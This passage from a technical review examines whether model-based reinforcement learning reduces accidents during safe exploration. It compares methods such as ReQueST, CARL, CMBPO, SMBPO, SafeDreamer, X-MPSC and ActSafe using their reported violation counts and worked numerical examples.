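Efficient exploration can also raise the rate. If some unfamiliar places are dangerous, an optimistic planner like H-UCRL reaches them sooner.

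When a single accident is unacceptable, saving samples helps but is far from enough. For the chance of any violation in 8,000 steps to stay below 1 per cent, the violation rate must be under about one in 800,000 per step, assuming that violations are independent. Over a million steps, it would have to be under about one in 100 million. The shorter training allows a rate 125 times higher, but a learner with a 5 per cent rate would still have to reduce it by a factor of 40,000.

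A better argument for short training is that people can supervise it. At 20 actions per second, 8,000 steps take under seven minutes and a million take almost 14 hours. Amodei and colleagues list human oversight as one route to safe exploration, but warn that an agent may explore too much or too fast for a person to check. Sample efficiency addresses the amount of exploration but not its speed, since nobody can judge 20 actions per second individually.

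*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani et al., 2019) combined a learned model with this kind of supervision in two small grid worlds. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps, and then a network trained on those decisions took over. The agent first planned with the learned model, then used its successful episodes to initialize a model-free learner. With the blocker, it entered 7 catastrophic states in one grid world and 22 in the other, compared with 54 and 157 for a purely model-free agent with a blocker. Without blockers, the combined agent entered 49 and 100, and the model-free agent entered 162 and 188.

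All the agents trained for 1,200 episodes, so the model-based agents had fewer accidents in total because they had fewer per episode, not because they trained for less time. The model-free baseline was REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that discards its data after each update. A model-free method that reuses its samples might have come closer to the model-based agents' accident count.

### Whether the saving comes from the model

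The claim that model-based agents need fewer samples is much weaker than these citations suggest, because REDQ, which uses no model, matched MBPO on four robot tasks. The paper by As and colleagues appeared three years after REDQ but shares a weakness with many earlier comparisons. Its model-free baseline, CPO (constrained policy optimization), learns only from data that its current policy has just collected, as PPO does.

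Their results also show that having a model doesn't by itself make an agent safe sooner. CPO and the earlier model-based method LAMBDA both needed roughly 1.5 million steps to meet the cost limit, while the new method, CERL, stayed within it throughout training. CERL and LAMBDA both learn a model from camera images, so the difference came from how they handled uncertainty and constraints. Eisele and colleagues similarly found that a model-based learner with no safety mechanism had at least 100 times as many failures as their method.

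Some recent model-based robots learn from very little data. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small unicycle robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real interaction and did much better than a conventional controller. Because that controller was not a model-free learner, the comparison doesn't show that the model was necessary.

### Predicting a danger the model has never met

A model can help an agent avoid a danger only if its predictions about that danger are accurate. The usual way to make them accurate is to collect data in the dangerous situations, which the agent is trying to avoid.

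Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a simple example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A simulated car has to steer around two forbidden areas, and its model learns from images in which the car never enters one of them. When the model simulates driving into that area, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe place elsewhere. A planner that relies on this prediction would treat the area as safe to drive through.

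One reply is that the agent often doesn't need to know what happens after an accident to avoid one. A model that has learned how steering changes a car's position can predict that the car will cross a line it has never crossed, and the agent then only needs to know that the line marks a danger. This works when the danger lies just beyond familiar states and the car still moves in the same way there, but it doesn't help with a patch of ice that looks like the rest of the road.

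The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Eisele and colleagues note that some states are still safe but inevitably lead to failure. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall, travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. It hasn't crashed, but no action can prevent a crash. A planner that looks 30 steps of 0.01 seconds ahead, as in the half-cheetah example, covers only the next 6 metres and doesn't predict the crash. The planner therefore needs either a longer horizon, over which prediction errors build up, or a learned estimate of which states still allow it to avoid failure.

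### ReQueST: judging unsafe behaviour inside a model

An agent may be able to predict where it is going but not know that the place is dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that lets a person explain this without waiting for an accident:

1. Train a dynamics model on existing data.
2. Use it to construct hypothetical behaviour for the person to judge.
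3. Ask the person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train an ensemble of reward models on the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied, then let the agent plan with both models in the real environment.

ReQueST looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, which exposes cases where the reward model overestimates the reward, and behaviour with a low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger. It also looks for behaviour on which the reward models disagree and behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled before.

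In one test, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal, so it rarely came near the trap, and was then tested from the opposite corner. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, while agents that had received feedback only on states they had visited entered it 75 per cent of the time.

This is weaker evidence for foresight than it seems, because Reddy and colleagues didn't require the hypothetical behaviour in this task to follow the dynamics model. ReQueST could therefore request labels for positions inside the trap without finding a route there. The researchers had designed the task so that this setting should work and one restricted to the model's predictions should fail. The result shows that it's useful to request labels for places the agent hasn't visited. Simulated users with access to the true rewards supplied the labels.

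The dynamics model also needs training data. Reddy and colleagues collected it with random actions, which they acknowledge may lead to unsafe states. They respond that one model can serve many later tasks, so the data doesn't have to be collected again for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random data.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this with real people. The agent sees a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and has to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to avoid the edge, spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and a model trained on their recordings learned to predict future images. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching predicted videos and drawing a curve of how good the behaviour was at each moment, with negative values near the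 edge.

ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than a standard model-free agent, depending on the size of the arena. All of its training falls were mistakes by the contractors. Even in the best case, the model-free agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. But it collected all three apples, while ReQueST's agent collected two on average.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure. The agent was about as safe as before, although its model was trained without any examples of falls. This is probably because the contractors gave negative ratings near the edge, so the agent turned back while its model was still reliable.

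This is good evidence that a model can help an agent avoid a danger missing from its data, provided that people can recognise the danger in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is very similar to one in which the cup breaks. People may also be unable to explore some tasks safely, or to recognise the harm when they see it.

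But the experiment doesn't support the argument from fewer samples. The contractors' recordings contain about 10 million frames of real interaction. ReQueST had few accidents because careful people collected its data, and it would have had few accidents even if a model-free agent had needed less data.

### Whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar states

A model that can't predict every danger should at least indicate when its predictions are unreliable. PETS uses disagreement between its networks for this purpose.

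Frauenknecht and colleagues turn the idea into a boundary. They allow an agent to use its model only where

u(s,a) < κ

where u measures the disagreement between the networks and κ is a threshold. In a two-dimensional example, the networks agreed near the training data and disagreed far from it, and the model's real errors followed much the same pattern. But the researchers assume that the networks are flexible enough to represent the environment. If they aren't, all of them can make the same mistake. Badly scaled targets can have the same effect, as they probably did with MBPO on the Control Suite.

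A threshold is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. For example, about 90 per cent of real outcomes should fall inside the model's 90 per cent prediction ranges. Engineers can check this on familiar data, but a good result there is little evidence that the model will be calibrated on a new kind of floor. Luo and Ma call it an open question how to obtain a model that is provably well calibrated when conditions change. They use an ensemble as a practical substitute and rely on it to extrapolate to states near those in the data.

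Seo and colleagues set their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data. They measure the ensemble's disagreement on familiar recordings that the model hasn't trained on, then choose ε so that

P(disagreement < ε, given familiar data) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of familiar cases fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed dangers. If the threshold is 0.3 and the networks' disagreement about an unfamiliar action is 0.5, the agent gets a warning. But if the networks all make the same mistake, their disagreement may be only 0.1, and the agent gets no warning even though the 95 per cent guarantee still holds. A guarantee about missed dangers would need examples of the unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

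What the agent checks also matters. In the car example, the predicted image after the car enters the forbidden area looks familiar, so testing that image alone would reveal nothing unusual. Seo and colleagues instead measure how much the networks disagree about the step that led to that image. They report that the resulting safety filter detected risks early in simulation and on a real robot arm. These results are encouraging for the tasks tested, but they don't extend the guarantee to unfamiliar dangers.

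CERL acts on this warning by requiring a policy to stay within the cost limit under every model in its ensemble. Suppose five models predict costs of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30, and the limit is 25. The average is 9.6, so an agent that used the average would accept the policy, but CERL rejects it because of the fifth model. But if all five models predict about 5 and the true cost is 40, CERL accepts a policy that exceeds the limit. Yarden As and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are among the possibilities the models cover, and acknowledge that this is hard to verify in practice.

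This caution can make an agent need more samples, so the safest model-based agents may not be the most sample-efficient. An agent that avoids everything it is uncertain about can't collect the data it needs to reduce that uncertainty, so it has to expand its familiar region from the edges. Eisele and colleagues' simulated walker stopped improving during training, which they take as a sign that their method expands this region too slowly when there are many state variables.

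### If model-free methods need no more samples

Shorter training may reduce harm, but that is not a reason to learn a model when a model-free method like REDQ needs as few samples as a model-based one on the same task. Any safety advantage of learning a model then has to come from using it to predict danger and from detecting when its predictions are unreliable.

Model-free agents can do some of this as well. They can learn a second Q-function for costs:

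Q^c(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ · E[ Q^c(s′,a′) ]

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. This function predicts the total future harm of an action without predicting the states in between. An agent could also train several such functions and treat their disagreement as a warning, much as PETS does with its networks. Cost estimates may be wrong in unfamiliar states too, and the networks may again agree on the same mistake.

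A model has a clearer advantage when the definition of danger changes. If a designer declares a room off limits after training, a planner can use its existing model to predict which actions lead there. A cost function has to be retrained on the new rule, although stored samples can suffice if the agent has been in that room before. ReQueST also depends on a model, because a person can judge a predicted video of an agent walking towards a cliff, but can't tell from a predicted cost of 0.8 what the agent is about to do.

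## Safe exploration with learned ensembles: four experiments

Between 2020 and 2022, four teams built agents with ensembles like the one in PETS and counted their accidents. All four report fewer accidents than at least some of their baselines, but most of the papers don't show whether the agents had fewer accidents per step or only trained for less time. The designers also gave the agents different information beforehand.

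### Choosing a plan by its worst predicted cost

PETS scores a plan by its average reward over all particles. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) also look at the worst cost that any network predicts.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a shortcut past a hazard or by a detour, and its ensemble of five networks predicts:

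| Plan | Networks 1 to 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | reward 10, no harmful steps | reward 4, two harmful steps |
| Detour | reward 7, no harmful steps | reward 7, no harmful steps |

PETS would take the shortcut, because its average reward is 8.8 and the detour's is 7. It would still do so with a penalty of 4 for each harmful step, because the shortcut averages 0.4 harmful steps and its score would fall only to 7.2. The penalty would have to exceed 4.5 to change the choice, and the designer can't know that number in advance. A planner that compares worst cases takes the detour regardless of the shortcut's reward, because the shortcut's worst case has two harmful steps and the detour's has none.

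Liu and colleagues' planner calculates two numbers for every plan:

- reward = Σ γ^t · (average over the networks of the reward at step t)
- cost = Σ β^t · (maximum over the networks of the cost at step t)

Each harmful state has a cost of 1, and β is a separate discount factor for costs. At each step, the planner uses the highest cost that any network predicts. If one network predicts harm at step 2 and another at step 6, the plan's cost includes both, although no single network predicts both.

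The search is the cross-entropy method from PETS with a different rule for picking the elites. The planner first discards every plan that breaks the safety constraint, then keeps the plans with the highest rewards among the rest. If every plan breaks the constraint, it keeps those with the lowest costs.

Discarding unsafe plans can work better than giving them a large penalty. Suppose the planner keeps the 12 best candidates as elites, but only four candidates are safe. With a penalty, the elites include eight unsafe plans, so the next round of candidates centres on the average of mostly unsafe plans. The robust planner continues with only the four safe ones.

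In the experiments, the planner looked only eight steps ahead, and β was 0.4. Harm at the eighth step therefore counted about 0.0016 times as much as harm at the first. When all plans looked harmful, the planner mainly favored those that postponed the harm.

The agent knew neither the dynamics nor which states were harmful. It received a signal of 0 or 1 after each real step and trained a classifier to predict that signal. If only 1 per cent of the samples are harmful, a classifier that labels everything safe is right 99 per cent of the time. The training procedure therefore stored safe and unsafe samples separately and limited the ratio between them in the training data.

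### Results in Safety Gym

Liu and colleagues tested the planner in OpenAI's Safety Gym, which runs in the MuJoCo simulator. In its Goal task, a robot drives to a circle on the floor, which moves to a random new place whenever the robot reaches it. The floor also has hazards (circular areas to avoid) and vases, which move when the robot touches them. Each step in a hazard or in contact with a vase adds 1 to the safety cost. The experiments used two robots, a simple "point" and a car. The second level of each task has more obstacles than the first.

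By default, a Safety Gym robot detects objects with a simulated lidar that gives separate readings for each kind of object. Liu and colleagues replaced these readings with the objects' relative coordinates, which are easier for a model to predict, and removed some noisy sensors. If the model-free baselines used the default observations, they had a harder task.

The robust planner had fewer violations in the first 10,000 training steps than two planners that subtract a penalty for predicted harm:

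| Task | Robust planner | Cross-entropy method with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

All three planners used the same type of model for the same number of steps, so a difference in violations is a difference per step. The robust planner had 3 to 15 times fewer violations than the cross-entropy method with a penalty, and collected slightly less reward. The worst-case rule may not explain the reduction. The other planners also simulated each plan with several networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to discarding unsafe plans.

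The main model-free baselines were CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost penalty to TRPO and adjusts its weight during training, raising it while the agent exceeds its cost limit. On the first Point task, the model-based planners needed 10,000 samples, half of them from random actions, while TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call this a 40-fold saving, but by their own sample counts it is 400-fold.

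They don't list the model-free agents' violations and say only that the totals were several orders of magnitude higher. These agents had a limit of 10 violations per episode, which allows a rough estimate. With Safety Gym's usual episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent exactly at the limit violates the constraint in 1 per cent of its steps, or 40,000 times in 4 million steps. The robust planner had far fewer violations in total, but its rate per step was below that 1 per cent only on the first Point task, at 0.16 per cent, and rose to 2.3 per cent on the second. Lowering the limit made the model-free agents' rewards fall sharply.

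Liu and colleagues accept that an agent without prior knowledge has to violate the constraints early in training. They consider it unrealistic to let a real robot violate them repeatedly and recommend training in a simulator first.

### CARL: learning about danger in a simulator

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, built such a simulator into their method, CARL. (This is not the Zhang who tuned PETS automatically.) CARL first trains a PETS agent in many variants of a task, where accidents do no damage. For example, the agent might drive cars of different widths without being told each car's width. The same steering can have different results in different cars, so the ensemble learns to predict a range of outcomes. CARL then plans cautiously in a new setting and keeps training its model on what happens there.

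CARL has two versions. CARL (Reward) scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its particles. In the shortcut example, with 20 particles, the worst ten are four that earn 4 and six that earn 10. They average 7.6, so this version would still take the shortcut.

CARL (State) uses the score

average reward − λ · Σ (share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step)

With its settings, a plan loses 10,000 points for every network that predicts a catastrophe at any step, so one such prediction is enough to rule out the shortcut. Unlike the robust planner, this version also counts how many networks predict a catastrophe. When every plan looks dangerous, it prefers one for which few networks do.

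Both versions need the reward function. CARL (State) also needs a label for every state in the first phase, stating whether it is catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues used four tasks:

| Task | What varied in the first phase | Hardest test | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | pole length, 0.4 to 0.8 | length 2.5 | the pole falls below the cart, or the cart leaves the rail |
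| Half-cheetah | which joint was disabled | front foot disabled | the head touches the floor |
| Turning a corner in a car | car width, 0.05 to 0.1 | width 0.2 | the car touches the edge of the road |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | ball size, 0.026 to 0.027 | size 0.029 | a ball falls |

PETS couldn't learn the robot-hand task, so the team added the same cautious rules to another model-based planner there.

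The most informative baseline was an ordinary model-based planner. It had the same first phase as CARL and also kept training in the new setting, but it chose plans by average reward. The other two baselines were model-free. One trained against an adversary that disturbed the robot, and its first phase had 2 or 20 times as many episodes as CARL's. The other was a version of PPO that trains to adapt quickly, and its first phase had 1,500 times as many episodes as CARL's.

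With the widest car, only CARL (State) managed the turn, while the other agents hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. On the half-cheetah, CARL (State) reached a return of about 1,400 within ten episodes and had the fewest catastrophes. The ordinary planner came close to 1,200. The adversarially trained agent also came close to 1,200 with 20 times the episodes, but it had a catastrophe every time.

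CARL (Reward) was much less reliable. It scored only 750 on the half-cheetah, and in the robot-hand task it dropped the balls more often than the ordinary planner did. Low reward is therefore a poor substitute for predicting danger directly.

With the longest poles, nearly every method, including both versions of CARL, failed in almost every episode. But CARL kept the pole up longer, so it had fewer failures per step.

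The ordinary planner had the same type of model and the same amount of training, so CARL's advantage over it comes from caution. In settings like those of the first phase, the ordinary planner already had few catastrophes and did slightly better than CARL (State) on the pole and driving tasks.

Making the car more cautious did not always make it safer. A network's output normally counted as a prediction of catastrophe when the probability was above 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.25, the car often did not make the turn, and it sometimes then drove into a different edge of the road that it had not encountered in the first phase.

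The accident counts cover only the new setting and leave out the first phase of training. This is reasonable if the first phase takes place in a simulator. Otherwise, the accidents in that phase would be real, and the method would have moved them earlier in training without preventing them.

### Training a constrained policy on simulated data

*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) trains a policy instead of searching for each action. Its method, CMBPO, generates short simulated rollouts with an ensemble of seven networks, as MBPO does. It then updates the policy with CPO, which raises the expected reward and is designed to keep the expected cost below a limit.

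The disagreement between the networks determines how far CMBPO relies on simulated data. A rollout stops once the disagreement along it has added up to a fixed amount. CMBPO also mixes in enough real samples to satisfy

(1 − α) · D ≤ d

where α is the share of real samples, D is the average disagreement and d is the limit. If D is 0.5 and d is 0.3, at least 40 per cent of the data must be real. If D doubles, the minimum rises to 70 per cent. In tests without these rules, stopping rollouts early clearly helped, while the benefit of adjusting the mixture was less certain.

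CMBPO also comes with a bound on the real cost of a new policy π′:

J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π) + L / (1−γ) + 4δε / (1−γ)

where ε = ε_π ε_m + γ (ε_π² + 2 ε_π ε_m) / (1−γ)

J_c(π) is the cost of the current policy, and the term with L is the change in cost that the model predicts. The last term allows for errors. ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies, ε_m is the model's largest error, and δ is the largest one-step error in the model's estimates of future cost. If the policy doesn't change, ε_π and the error term are both zero, because the cost stays the same however inaccurate the model is.

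With γ = 0.97, δ = 5 and both differences at 0.01, the last term is about 6.5. If the cost limit is 10, the current cost and the predicted change can total at most 3.5. But ε_m is a total variation distance, like the model error in MBPO's bound, so it is 1 in a simulator without noise. The last term is then about 440, and the bound can't be used to show that any useful update stays within the limit. CMBPO replaces the largest errors with averages and uses the networks' disagreement in place of the model's real error, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

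The designers gave CMBPO the cost function and the rule for when an episode ends, and it learned the dynamics and the reward. It had three tasks:

- The Ant runs forward without coming too close to walls that can topple.
- The half-cheetah runs without coming too close to a moving object ahead of it.
- The Ant runs in a circle without leaving a corridor.

According to Zanger and colleagues, CMBPO reached the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also list the cost that each method accumulated before it had a policy that met the cost limit and reached a given return:

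| Task and target return | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with walls, 2,500 | 18,000 | 527,000 | 422,000 | 385,000 |
| Half-cheetah, 3,000 | 58,000 | 100,000 | 515,000 | 223,000 |
| Ant in a circle, 2,000 | 107,000 | 2,395,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,576,000 |

CMBPO's total cost was 21 and 14 times lower than the best baseline's on the two Ant tasks, and 1.7 times lower on the half-cheetah. The Ant ratios are close to the saving in samples, so CMBPO was probably about as safe per step as the baselines on those tasks. If CMBPO used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than CPO on the half-cheetah, its cost per step there was roughly 6 to 12 times as high.

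Zanger and colleagues acknowledge that CMBPO stayed within the limit slightly less consistently during training than the constrained baselines. They attribute this to poor estimates early on, when the agent learns from short simulated rollouts.

The results come from four runs of CMBPO and two of each baseline. CMBPO also did badly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot's sensors show only part of the situation and many state variables change together.

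### A penalty that makes danger unattractive

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculated how large a penalty has to be to keep an agent from entering an unsafe state. The designer specifies which states count as violations, but the agent has to learn which other states are irrecoverable, such as when a car can no longer stop before hitting a wall.

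The calculation assumes that a violation follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state. In the training problem, an agent that commits a violation stays in that state forever and receives −C at every step. An unsafe action can therefore earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps, followed by −C forever:

[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H* ] / (1−γ)

A safe action lets the agent stay safe forever and earn at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. That is worth at least r_min / (1−γ). The safe action is always better if

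C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps. This is equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 11 when the violation occurs. If violations can take 100 steps, C must exceed 1.7, and if they can take 500, it must exceed 151. The agent also has to predict that many steps ahead.

This result requires the true dynamics. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model predicts a set of possible next states, and that this set contains the real one for every state and action. They call such a model calibrated. The agent then learns pessimistic values by assuming the worst outcome in the set:

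Q(s,a) = r + γ · min over predicted s′ of [ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

These pessimistic values are never higher than the true ones. If at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min / (1−γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. In an unfamiliar state, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee a safe action.

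The practical algorithm, SMBPO, adds the penalty to MBPO but averages over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one. Taking the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore well.

In an invented example, four networks value a risky action at 55, while the fifth predicts a violation worth −11. The average is 41.8, so SMBPO prefers the risky action to a safe one worth 40. The theorem's agent would value the risky action at −11 and choose the safe one.

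Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on the hopper, the half-cheetah, the ant and the humanoid, with rollouts of ten steps. Falling over counted as a violation for every robot except the half-cheetah, whose violation was hitting the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the agent wouldn't learn safety from the reward.

SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of four model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. Ordinary MBPO learned about as fast but had more violations, so SMBPO's advantage over it came from the penalty rather than faster learning. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed the improvement in reward.

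The main results are graphs of return against total violations. These graphs don't show whether a method has fewer violations because it learns quickly or because its violation rate is low.

### Fewer violations per step or only in total

| Method | What the designers supplied | Samples, compared with model-free baselines | Violations in total | Violations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planner | easier observations | 400 times fewer on one task | several orders of magnitude fewer than model-free methods | 3 to 15 times fewer than the cross-entropy planner with a penalty |
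| CARL (State) | reward function, safety labels, harmless practice | 2 to 1,500 times fewer episodes in the first phase | generally fewer in the new setting; first phase not counted | fewer than the same planner without caution |
| CMBPO | cost function, rule for ending episodes | 10 to 20 times fewer | 1.7 to 21 times fewer than the best baseline | about equal, or higher on the half-cheetah |
| SMBPO | list of unsafe states | no ratio given | a fraction of the model-free total | probably fewer than MBPO |

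The clearest reductions per step come from comparing agents that have the same type of model when only one has an extra rule for avoiding danger. Because both agents have a model, these comparisons show the value of the rule but don't show that an agent needs a model to be safe.

CMBPO comes closest to testing the argument from fewer samples. It and its constrained baselines had the same cost limit, and an agent that maximises reward has little reason to stay far below its limit, so one would expect similar violation rates. On the Ant tasks, CMBPO's shorter training led to proportionally less harm, but the half-cheetah result shows that this does not always happen.

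Weak baselines may again explain much of the saving in samples. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO all discard their data after each update. SMBPO was compared with a stronger baseline, SQRL, a model-free method that reuses old samples and rejects actions whose learned risk estimate is too high. None of the four experiments included a safety-constrained version of REDQ, which would test whether the model itself saves samples.

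### SafeDreamer: planning with one world model

Later work applied similar planning rules to camera images. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extended DreamerV3 so that its model also predicts costs. The agent learns to estimate the total cost beyond the end of a plan, so it can account for dangers beyond the robust planner's eight-step horizon.

One version of SafeDreamer searches for a plan before every action. For each candidate plan, it multiplies the average predicted cost per step by the episode length and compares the result with the cost limit. Ignoring discounting, a 15-step plan with one harmful step would correspond to about 67 harmful steps in a 1,000-step episode, so it would fail a limit of 25. If enough plans pass, the agent chooses among them by reward. Otherwise, it looks for the lowest-cost plans.

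A second version also subtracts a weighted estimate of long-term cost from the reward of the plans that pass. The weight depends on the costs of real episodes. A third version saves time by training a policy on 15-step simulated rollouts, so it doesn't need to search when it acts.

SafeDreamer uses a single world model rather than comparing predictions across an ensemble. It uses predicted costs to avoid unsafe actions and has no separate signal that a prediction may be unreliable.

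Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer incurs nearly zero cost on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark with both camera images and simpler sensor readings, and outperforms competing model-based and model-free methods. They argue that model-free methods with a penalty on cost often fail when the cost limit is close to zero, because they either exceed it or don't complete the task. But SafeDreamer also learns what is harmful from its own experience, so a low final cost doesn't mean it was safe while learning.

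Safe SLAC, which their review of earlier work covers, resembles MR.Q. It learns a compressed model of camera images but neither plans with it nor trains its policy on simulated data. It performed about as well as LAMBDA, which does train on simulated data, so in safe learning too, some of the benefit of a model may come from better features.

Eisele and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that a model isn't enough without a safety mechanism.

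### Starting with a controller that is already safe

An agent that has to learn about danger from its own accidents can't be safe from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by starting with data from a controller that is already safe. The controller can be simple and perform the task badly, as long as it keeps the system stable in a small region. They collected 8,000 samples for each task, which takes less than three minutes at 50 samples per second.

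Their method, X-MPSC, trains five networks on this data and uses them to check each action that a learning agent proposes. It looks for the smallest change to the action that satisfies two conditions under all five networks:

- The predicted states, with a margin for uncertainty, stay within the safety limits.
- The plan ends in a region from which the safe controller could take over.

If no such plan exists, X-MPSC keeps following the last one it found. As the agent collects data, the region where plans may end gradually grows. The update uses an older estimate of the safe region, so the agent doesn't immediately rely on its newest predictions.

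The argument that this keeps the agent safe needs four assumptions: a safe controller exists; the system starts where that controller works; disturbances are limited and the dynamics don't change abruptly; and the ensemble's predictions cover what actually happens. Gronauer and colleagues call the last assumption very strong, because the model is reliable only near its training data.

The four experiments tested X-MPSC on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-joint arm and a simulated drone. It generally had significantly fewer safety violations than five other methods, including CPO and SQRL, even though SQRL and one other baseline started with examples of violations. Its final reward was usually somewhat lower than the best-performing baseline's.

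Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20 per cent, reduced violations by another factor of about ten, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none with the drone. The pole on the cart remained difficult because it starts in an unstable position and the agent quickly reaches states it can't yet control.

X-MPSC is hard to apply to complicated robots. The search for a safe action takes so much computation that the networks had at most 20 units per layer, and the team set limits on only two state variables per task. The search usually failed in no more than 2 per cent of steps, but in the worst case on the two-joint arm it failed in about 39 per cent. After many failures in a row, X-MPSC replaces its strict limits with penalties, so it can no longer rule out a violation even in its own model's predictions.

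## ActSafe and SBSRL: safe exploration with proofs

X-MPSC starts with a safe controller and gradually enlarges the region in which its agent may act. Several related methods provably keep the agent safe throughout learning, given certain assumptions about the real system. For complicated robots, the researchers replaced the models used in the proofs with neural networks.

### Checking a region before entering it

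*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method of this kind. It counts a state as safe if the agent can recover from it. A self-driving car, for example, may try something new only if it can return to driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which the policy always gets back to its goal. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), learned this region through experiments that stayed inside it with high probability. The 2017 method also improves the policy, which can enlarge the region.

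The method checks a region with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. A mechanical system's energy is often a good choice for v. If one step under the policy lowers v from every state where v is at most c, the system never leaves that set and eventually reaches the goal.

The agent doesn't know the real next state, but a Gaussian process predicts it with a margin of error. The method therefore requires v to fall even at the upper end of that margin. Suppose v is now 4. If the model predicts 3.0 ± 0.8 for the next step, the highest plausible value is 3.8 and the state passes. If it predicts 3.0 ± 1.3, v could rise to 4.3 and the state fails. More data can narrow the margin, so the same state may pass later. The algorithm works as follows:

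1. Start with a policy that is safe in a small region around the goal.
2. Find the policy with the largest c for which every state in the region passes the check.
3. Try an action about which the model is uncertain, provided that it keeps the system inside the region.
4. Update the model and return to step 2.

In a simulation, a neural network policy learned to balance a pendulum this way, and the pendulum never fell. The method is hard to apply to larger systems because it checks the region on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and the half-cheetah, with 17, would need 10³⁴.

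### ActSafe's plausible models

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) checks whole policies instead of individual states. The paper notes that the 2017 method needs a generative simulator and so doesn't suit an agent that learns in ordinary episodes. Its method, ActSafe, chooses a policy, runs it for an episode of T steps, and updates its model with the results.

For every state and action, the model gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ. ActSafe treats a function f as a plausible description of the dynamics if

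|f − μ| ≤ βσ

for every state, action and state variable. The number β sets the width of the range. ActSafe keeps only the functions that fit this range after every episode, so the set of plausible models can shrink but never grow.

A policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. If this cost is within the limit d and the real dynamics are in the set, the policy is safe. The theorem adds a further condition, which makes the set of safe policies grow outwards from the starting policies. A new policy can enter only if some policy already in the set satisfies

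pessimistic cost + D ≤ d

where D is an upper limit on how much the two policies' costs can differ, given how differently they act.

ActSafe first ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that visits the states and actions where the model's uncertainty is greatest. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. CERL, an earlier method from three of the same researchers, also stays within a pessimistic limit but only maximises reward, so it may never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

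### An example with three models and two policies

Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know how slippery the floor is. It has three plausible models, two policies and a cost limit of 25:

| Policy | Model A: good grip | Model B: medium grip | Model C: slippery | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Fast | 6 | 18 | 40 | 40 |

ActSafe accepts only the slow policy. It rejects the fast one, although that policy meets the cost limit under two of the three models and its average cost of 21.3 is below the limit.

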